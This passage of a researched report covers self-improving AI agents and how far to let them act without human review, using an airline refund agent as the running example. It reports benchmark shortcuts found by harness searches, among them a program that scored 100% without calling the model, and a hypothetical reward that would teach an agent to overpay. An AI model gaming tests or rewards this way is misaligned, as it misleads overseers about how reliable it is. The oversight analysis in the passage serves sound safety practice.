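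Five rounds are far fewer than the 20 in a typical Meta-Harness search, and the original harness may have left little to improve on these tasks. Letting Claude Opus 4.8 edit its harness as it played raised its score from 43.3 to 77.5 on unfamiliar video games that gave detailed feedback. The agent wrote itself tools for jobs such as comparing two screens. But Wang and colleagues let the harness adapt to each game separately and counted the best score in the run, so the result shows that an agent can adapt well to one task but doesn't show whether its changes will help with others.

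Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, tried to find out where the gains come from. They removed any shortcuts they could find from the improved harness and gave the original harness as much computing as the improved one used. They then divided the gain into three parts:

overfitting = improved harness − improved harness without shortcuts

extra computing = original harness with a matching budget − original harness

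remainder = improved harness without shortcuts − original harness with a matching budget

Each term is a score, and the three parts add up to the total gain. In the 21 experiments with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain on average and extra computing for 14%. The overfitting figure is a minimum because some shortcuts may have gone unnoticed.

The shortcuts were sometimes blatant. In one benchmark of multiple-choice mathematics questions, 21 of the 35 search questions included the option that another answer was correct but a stronger result could be proven. That option was right every time, and all three harness-editing systems in the study learned to choose it. On a benchmark of simulated household chores, one search produced a 503-line program that scored 100% without calling the language model.

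A held-out test didn't expose either shortcut because the held-out tasks had the same quirks. One small model with an improved harness correctly answered all 53 held-out mathematics questions that had the telltale option, but only 22 of the other 71. Choosing the version with the best score on separate validation tasks helped in 10 of 16 experiments and hurt in 6. The remainder doesn't prove real improvement either. In two software engineering experiments, Ding and colleagues attributed the entire gain to the remainder, yet the new harness did worse than the original on held-out tasks.

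The household program can be useful even though it makes no model calls, since a workflow can be the better choice for uniform tasks. But a program that matches fixed phrases may fail when the wording changes. The airline should therefore read the code an agent proposes and draw its held-out tests from later months, different routes or different sources than the search tests. Otherwise, code that relies on a quirk shared by both sets of tests can look like an improvement.

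### Training the model on its own runs

The most permanent place to store a lesson is the model's weights. In the simplest approach, a developer selects good runs and trains the model to imitate them. This selection has the same weakness as a memory built from successes, and if a run only looks good, the model learns to repeat its mistake.

Reinforcement learning instead has the model attempt tasks and rewards what works. In GRPO, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets a score relative to the rest of the group:

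advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Suppose the agent attempts a refund eight times and succeeds six times, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of 0.58 and each failure gets an advantage of −1.73. Training makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and that task doesn't change the model.

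This helps explain why training often makes an agent steadier without teaching it many new tasks, as in Milletarì and Kundu's comparison. Results from other studies differ on whether reinforcement learning widens the range of tasks a model can do. That seems to depend partly on what the model already knows and how hard the training tasks are.

Learning from live customers is harder than learning from a benchmark. The airline can't issue the same real refund eight times and compare the results, so it would need a realistic simulation or a method that learns from single runs. It would also need a reliable reward. If it rewarded every run that led to no complaint, it would reward most double payments, because customers who receive too much rarely complain. The model could then learn to overpay while its score rose. Rare, expensive failures are especially hard to train away because there are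 few examples of them.

*Harness-R1* (2026) trains a model to edit the harness, using the results of running each edit. The training is still costly, but the model produces code that an engineer can read before using it. This seems a better fit for an airline than training the customer service model directly, at least for changes that affect payments.

### Are these gains in reliability?

GEPA, ACE, *Meta-Harness* and the later harness studies mostly report average success, which can rise because an agent solves new tasks or because it more often solves tasks it could already solve. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects by running each task up to 128 times with the original and improved harnesses.

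On a legal classification test, an improved harness raised a small open model's average success rate by about 25 percentage points. About 21 of those points came from tasks the model had already solved at least once in 64 attempts. With the improved harness, the small model beat one six times its size by 16 points on a single attempt, but with 64 attempts the larger model solved more tasks, 60% against 56%. Kim and colleagues treat this as a limitation because they are interested in agents that extend their own abilities, but an airline mostly wants to turn occasional successes into frequent ones.

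Some changes did make new tasks possible. One question was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question as its second search, so it never found the right page in 128 attempts. The improved harness searched for the name it had just found and answered correctly 122 times. But on the hardest questions of this kind, the improved harness still solved fewer than the original harness did with a larger model.

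Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues measured reliability most directly. They had agents attempt desktop tasks three times each, then had a model turn the successes and failures into a plan for the next three runs. They repeated this once more and scored each round by pass^3:

| Model | No plan | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 61.8% | 65.1% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 38.2% | 43.5% | 42.4% |
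| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 63.2% | 66.2% |

GPT-5 became more reliable, but Claude became significantly less so after the first round. The researchers suspect that Claude often made changes through code, which the software that reviewed its runs couldn't easily detect, so the plans were based on incomplete feedback. The researchers also told the system which runs had actually succeeded, information that a deployed agent often lacks. The agents repeated the same tasks, so the results don't show whether the plans would help with new ones.

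### Choosing where to put a lesson

| Place | Cost of finding a good change | When it takes effect | How to undo it | How to inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | A set of tests and a few rewrites | Next release | Restore the old version | Read the description and code |
| Instructions | Often hundreds or thousands of runs if automated | Next run | Restore the old text | Easy until the text grows long |
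| Memory | A few model calls per logged run | Next run | Delete the tip and anything derived from it | Each tip is easy to read, but their combined effect isn't |
| Harness code | Dozens of versions, each tested on many tasks | Next release | Restore the old code | An engineer can read it, given time |
| Weights | Often tens of thousands of runs | After training and a full round of tests | Restore the old weights, losing the good lessons too | Only through tests |

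A lesson that must apply every time, such as never paying a refund twice, belongs in a tool or the harness, where software can enforce it. Instructions suit matters of judgement, such as when to ask a customer for more details. Memory suits advice that only some tasks need. Training makes most sense for a company with many similar runs, a reliable way to score them, and a model whose weights it can change. Many companies rent their models and can't change the weights.

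The fix for Ms Ruiz's failure could have gone into any of these places. An instruction to check the travel date would have been quicker to write than a new layout for the search results, but it would use tokens on every run, and the model might still overlook it. The new layout helps every agent that uses the tool.

Lessons can also become obsolete when the model changes. Anthropic removed reminders from Claude Code that had helped early models but held back later ones. The mathematics harness in *Meta-Harness* helped all five models, but the gains ranged from 1.6 to 8.7 points. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), different models produced completely different edits from the same starting harness, which suggests that many edits correct the habits of one model.

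It therefore helps to record which failure each lesson came from and which model it was meant for. When the airline adopts a new model, it can run the same tests with and without each group of lessons, then delete the groups that no longer help. It should keep the tests, including Ms Ruiz's, because customers will still book two trips to Denver whichever model it uses.

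## Deciding how much an agent may do without review

An airline's refund agent will get some refunds wrong, however much the airline improves it. If an employee checks each refund before it goes out, most of those mistakes take a few minutes to correct, but every mistake reaches a customer if the agent pays refunds directly.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent needs to be more reliable the more it does alone. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable as an autonomous system. They suggest that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because a programmer reviews the code before using it.

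Suppose the agent drafts 1,000 refunds and gets 900 right. Working out a refund from scratch takes $10 of an employee's time, and checking a draft takes $3. If employees catch 80 of the 100 wrong drafts and redo them, the work costs $3,800 instead of $10,000, and 20 wrong refunds go out rather than the 100 that would go out unchecked. The saving depends on checking being much cheaper than doing the work, so the drafts would save very little if employees had to reread the policy and recalculate every amount.

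### When review pays for itself

Ordinary expected-value arithmetic gives a rule for when to review. Review is worth its cost when

failure probability × share of failures the reviewer catches × loss per failure > cost of one review

Suppose the agent gets 4% of refunds wrong, reviewers catch 80% of those, and a review costs $3. If a wrong refund loses the airline $200, a review prevents an average loss of $6.40 and is worth doing. If a wrong refund loses $20, a review prevents an average loss of only $0.64, which is less than it costs. Reviews break even when a wrong refund loses about $94.

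The rule assumes that catching a failure prevents the whole loss and that reviewers never reject good work. If reviewers rejected 2% of correct refunds, and each rejection cost $10 in delay and rework, the average cost of a review would rise by about $0.19. This hardly matters here, but it would if delays were expensive.

Rare, large losses can matter more than frequent, small ones. If one failure in 500 costs $50,000 and the others cost $20 each, the average loss is about $120, and review becomes worth its cost. An airline that has never had a $50,000 failure can't reliably estimate how often one will occur, so it would do better to cap the amount the payment tool can pay than to rely on the average.

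The same rule applies to automated checks, which cost much less. A check that costs two cents and catches 30% of failures prevents an average loss of $0.24 per $20 refund. An automated comparison with the booking record can therefore be worthwhile even for refunds that may be too small to justify an employee's time.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

If the agent reports how confident it is in each refund, the airline can apply the rule to each one separately, using 1 minus the confidence as the failure probability. If a failure would cost $200, the airline would review any refund with a confidence below about 98%. If it would cost $20, the threshold would be about 81%.

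A confidence threshold works only if the confidence scores are accurate. Rabanser and colleagues give an invented example of a team whose software blocks a code change whenever a reviewing agent is at least 85% confident that it contains a bug. After a month, the team finds that the agent's 90%-confidence warnings are right only 55% of the time, and the rule has blocked dozens of good changes.

Even well-calibrated confidence scores are a poor guide to which refunds to review if they don't separate the good refunds from the bad ones. Suppose 40 of the airline's 1,000 refunds are failures, and it reviews the 200 with the lowest confidence. Those 200 might contain 32 of the failures if the scores are useful, but only about eight if they are useless.

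| Plan | Cost of reviews | Losses prevented | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | $3,000 | $6,400 | $3,400 |
| Review 200, useful scores | $600 | $5,120 | $4,520 |
| Review 200, useless scores | $600 | $1,280 | $680 |

Routing beats reviewing everything if the agent's scores are useful, but it is much worse if they aren't, because the 800 refunds that nobody reads still contain 32 failures. The Princeton tests suggest that an airline shouldn't assume its agent's scores are useful, since scores got better at separating successes from failures on customer service tasks but not on general research tasks.

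Reviewing a random sample of the high-confidence cases shows whether the confidence scores are accurate. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes teams that did this with an LLM judge, which scored its confidence in each response. Experts received the low-confidence cases and a random share of the others. In the airline example, if the scores are accurate, reviewers should find failures in about 16% of the low-confidence refunds and 1% of the rest. If they find failures in 4% of both groups, the scores don't help identify which refunds need review.

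The airline can also choose cases for human review using facts that don't depend on the agent's assessment of its own work, such as a large amount, two similar bookings or a retried payment. The ride-hailing company Lyft sends sensitive issues involving fraud or safety to people, according to Lorica.

### Reviewers who approve too readily

The review rule is sensitive to the share of failures that reviewers catch. With the $200 loss, review costs more than it saves if they catch fewer than 37.5%. Reviewers could easily fall below that, because people who have approved hundreds of correct refunds in a row tend to stop reading them closely. A better agent can make reviewers even less attentive, because they see fewer mistakes.

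A long run of approvals may mean that a reviewer has stopped checking. If 4% of refunds are wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of those, the reviewer has only about a 4% chance of approving 100 refunds in a row. But such a run could also mean that the agent has improved, and the approval record alone isn't enough to tell which.

In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) suggest a test to distinguish the two explanations. The company occasionally gives reviewers a proposal it knows is wrong, and software blocks the action if they approve it. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the airline can use a catch rate of 60% in the review rule instead of a guess. Hsu and colleagues also recommend tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal.

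Planted errors give only a rough estimate, because they may be easier to spot than real ones and 20 is a small sample. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that these measures still need calibration and that employees need protection from managers who would punish them over the results. A poor result may be due more to the workload or the layout of the approval screen than to the reviewer.

### Releasing an agent in stages

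An airline can't know in advance how often its agent will fail with real customers, so it makes sense to extend the agent's permissions gradually. In a trial, the agent works on real requests, but its payments aren't processed and employees serve the same customers as usual. Next, the agent prepares refunds and an employee approves each one. It might then pay refunds of up to $90 without approval, a limit the payment tool enforces. Employees would still approve larger refunds and check a random sample of the small ones. Only after that would the airline raise the limit or let the agent rebook flights.

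Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a pilot to real use, much as aircraft systems need certification. To illustrate with invented numbers, the airline might require the following before the agent pays anyone without approval.

| Dimension | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Five correct runs out of five on 95% of test requests |
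| Robustness | Success rate falls by no more than two points on reworded requests |
| Predictability | The least confident fifth of refunds contains at least half of the failures |
| Safety | No double or unauthorised payments in 3,000 simulated refunds |

The minimums should be separate, so that a high score for consistency can't make up for double payments. Rabanser and colleagues warn that developers can optimise for such scores without fixing the underlying faults, and that good scores are necessary for deployment but not sufficient.

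The airline should also decide in advance when to withdraw a permission. Suppose employees check 100 random refunds a week and normally find four wrong. If the airline suspends unreviewed payments whenever they find nine or more, chance alone will trigger a suspension about once a year. If the true failure rate rises to 10%, the rule has about a 68% chance of triggering in the first week. For severe failures, the airline shouldn't wait for the weekly count. One duplicate payment should be enough to pause payments while an engineer looks for the cause.

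Withdrawal is practical only if the airline still has employees who can handle refunds, and it should also keep the previous version of the agent working. This matters most when the model changes. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey by the technology news site VentureBeat in which 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a working system within the past year. Of those, 70% needed at least a few weeks of engineering beyond the change itself, and only 13% found it almost effortless. Pan and colleagues found that some teams keep old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade can break an agent that worked before. An agent with a new model should therefore go back to an earlier stage, even if the new model scores better on benchmarks.

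### A reliability profile for a bank's agent

Hsu and colleagues propose a standard document for recording these decisions. Their September 2026 working draft comes from a group that includes MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, and a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. Each profile makes a claim about one deployed agent, including its model, tools and permissions. The claim has the scope

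S = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

where T is the level of autonomy, O is the setting in which the agent works, A⁺ and A⁻ are the actions it may and may not take, and C is the set of controls around it. There are five levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the agent does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or makes suggestions | Performs the task |
| T1 | Helps with single actions | Starts each action |
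| T2 | Carries out a task with several steps | Approves every material action |
| T3 | Handles the whole task | Steps in when the agent asks for help |
| T4 | Acts without approval, within limits that software enforces | Receives a notice afterwards |

One example is a bank's agent for payments that need correcting. The bank sets the agent's level at T2, which allows it to read and analyse records, draft documents and write internal notes, but not to move money or contact customers. If it tries to move money, software blocks the call and logs the attempt. The bank has tested these limits itself, which is the second of three levels of evidence. At the first level, the bank only compiles its documents and settings, and at the third, an independent assessor runs the tests. When the supplier releases a new version of the model, the bank suspends the profile until it has retested the agent.

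A profile also lists conditions that the agent must meet whatever its average score. An agent that investigates possible money laundering, for example, must never invent a fact in a report or try to close a case. The claim expires after one month, or sooner if there is a material change.

An agent's level depends on what people do as well as on its settings. If the approval records show that reviewers accept everything without reading it, Hsu and colleagues would classify a T2 agent as T3. They also point out that a well-designed T4 agent may be safer than a T3 agent, because it has a tested way of stopping safely, while a T3 agent depends on a person who may have stopped paying attention.

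An agent's autonomy also has to be weighed together with the actions it can take. Considering actions alone, Hsu and colleagues rate an agent that reads records without supervision as less risky than one that drafts a bank transfer for a person to approve with a single click. Under their scheme, an airline agent that pays small refunds without approval would combine the highest level of autonomy with an action they class as irreversible, so it would need much stronger controls than the bank's agent, even though the sums are small.

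The draft is a proposal and reports no results from real deployments. It defines reliability as staying within intended limits, which is closer to what other researchers call safety, although its tests also cover whether the agent does the task correctly. It does not specify important numbers, such as how many times to repeat a test. An agent can easily pass a condition such as "no attempt to close a case" in 20 runs and fail it in 2,000. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that a bank testing its own agents has a reason to describe them favourably.

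### What organisations do

Pan and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how developers limit agents. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, then focused on 86 survey responses about systems in use or in pilots. Of the 60 who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. Research prototypes ran for much longer.

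The interviews suggest why. Sixteen of the 20 teams had fixed the main sequence of steps in advance. One agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the coverage, reviews the medical need and then identifies risks, and can choose how to proceed only within each step. Another agent investigates software incidents and writes reports for engineers but can't change the live system. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with rigorous automated tests. Fourteen teams used models without further training, partly because they would have to repeat the training whenever the model changed.

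People also do most of the checking. Of 31 survey respondents, 74% used human evaluation, 52% used an LLM judge and 42% used fixed rules. Many combined methods. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no formal set of test tasks and relied on user feedback and on comparing versions in use.

These percentages are rough, since 74% of 31 people has a margin of error of about 15 points. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas, and the researchers recruited many participants through their professional networks. The study looked at agents that had reached users and had no comparable group of failed projects, so it can't show that short runs and human checks made these agents succeed.

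Surveys of managers are less consistent, partly because the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. RCPmag (2026) reports a survey by the cloud services company Caylent in which 98% of business leaders would let agents make changes to live systems under specific conditions. Fortune (2025) describes a survey in which only 6% of more than 600 technology leaders fully trusted agents to handle essential business processes from start to finish. The same person could give both answers, since "under specific conditions" allows for almost any safeguard. Caylent sells related services, as does Workato, which co-produced the second survey.

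VentureBeat's surveys suggest that companies became more cautious in the summer of 2026. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that in July, 75% of organisations using autonomous agents allowed some changes to live systems on the basis of automated tests alone, or planned to within a year. In August, that share was 56%, and the share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future had risen from 20% to 42%.

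The drop is probably too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that any company changed its mind. VentureBeat surveyed different people each month, and they chose to take part. Of the 140 respondents in August, 53% had the final say on buying AI, compared with 44% in July. Plumb notes that the share also fell among those with the final say, from 88% to 61%, so the change in job roles doesn't explain the drop, though other differences between the samples could. The 56% combines 32% who already allowed such changes with 24% who were only working towards allowing them.

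Figures in other reports of these surveys may also not be directly comparable. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), published in July, gives 66% of 157 organisations, apparently including those with no autonomous agents. Counted that way, the August figure would be 47%.

Companies have good reason to be cautious about automated tests. In the August survey, 61% of respondents whose organisations test agents before release had seen at least one AI feature pass the tests and then fail customers within the past year. The figure doesn't show how often this happens, because a company with one failure in 50 releases counts the same as a company with ten.

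Lorica's November 2026 review of companies outside the technology industry found a similar pattern, in which agents are widely used but have little authority. At Duke Energy, agents coordinate simulations for planning the electricity grid, but engineers check the output and decide what to do with it. At DBS Bank, 70 to 80 specialised agents work in a chain to help prepare credit reports, and people are still responsible for the final analysis. These are selected examples, so they can't show how common the pattern is.

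### Do tight limits hold agents back?

Pan and colleagues see tight limits as good engineering. Developers accept a less capable agent in return for one they can control. The researchers think human involvement may last as a deliberate design choice instead of disappearing as models improve. Some managers seem to agree. In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, reported in its *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 75% of leaders said that people working with agents create more value than automation by agents alone. Yet 61% expected most of their agents to be generally autonomous within four years, with people overseeing them.

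The case against tight limits is that they quickly become outdated. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4.1, and agents can now attempt much longer tasks, with 50% time horizons of up to 27 hours. An agent may take hundreds of steps on a task that long. Stopping it every ten steps would waste much of its ability and produce so many approval requests that people would probably stop reading them.

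A 50% success rate on long tasks is a reason to stop using the number of steps as a measure of risk, but it doesn't justify letting an agent make payments. An agent can read 200 records without doing any damage, while a single payment can be a costly mistake. Lorica similarly distinguishes limiting an agent's authority from limiting how it reasons. An engineer at Lyft told him that overly scripted workflows can prevent agents from handling situations that developers didn't foresee. The airline could let its agent choose how to investigate a complicated booking, while the payment tool still blocks any large refund that an employee hasn't approved.

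Limits on authority should also change as evidence builds up. If the agent's failure rate fell from 4% to 1%, reviewing a refund with $200 at stake would prevent an average loss of only $1.60, and the airline would waste $1.40 on every review. If it stopped reviewing while the rate was still 4%, it would lose $3.40 per refund. In this example, relaxing the limit too early costs more than twice as much per refund as relaxing it too late, so the airline should wait for good evidence, but not indefinitely. It can collect that evidence from the refunds it already reviews. After it stops reviewing every refund, it should keep checking a random sample.
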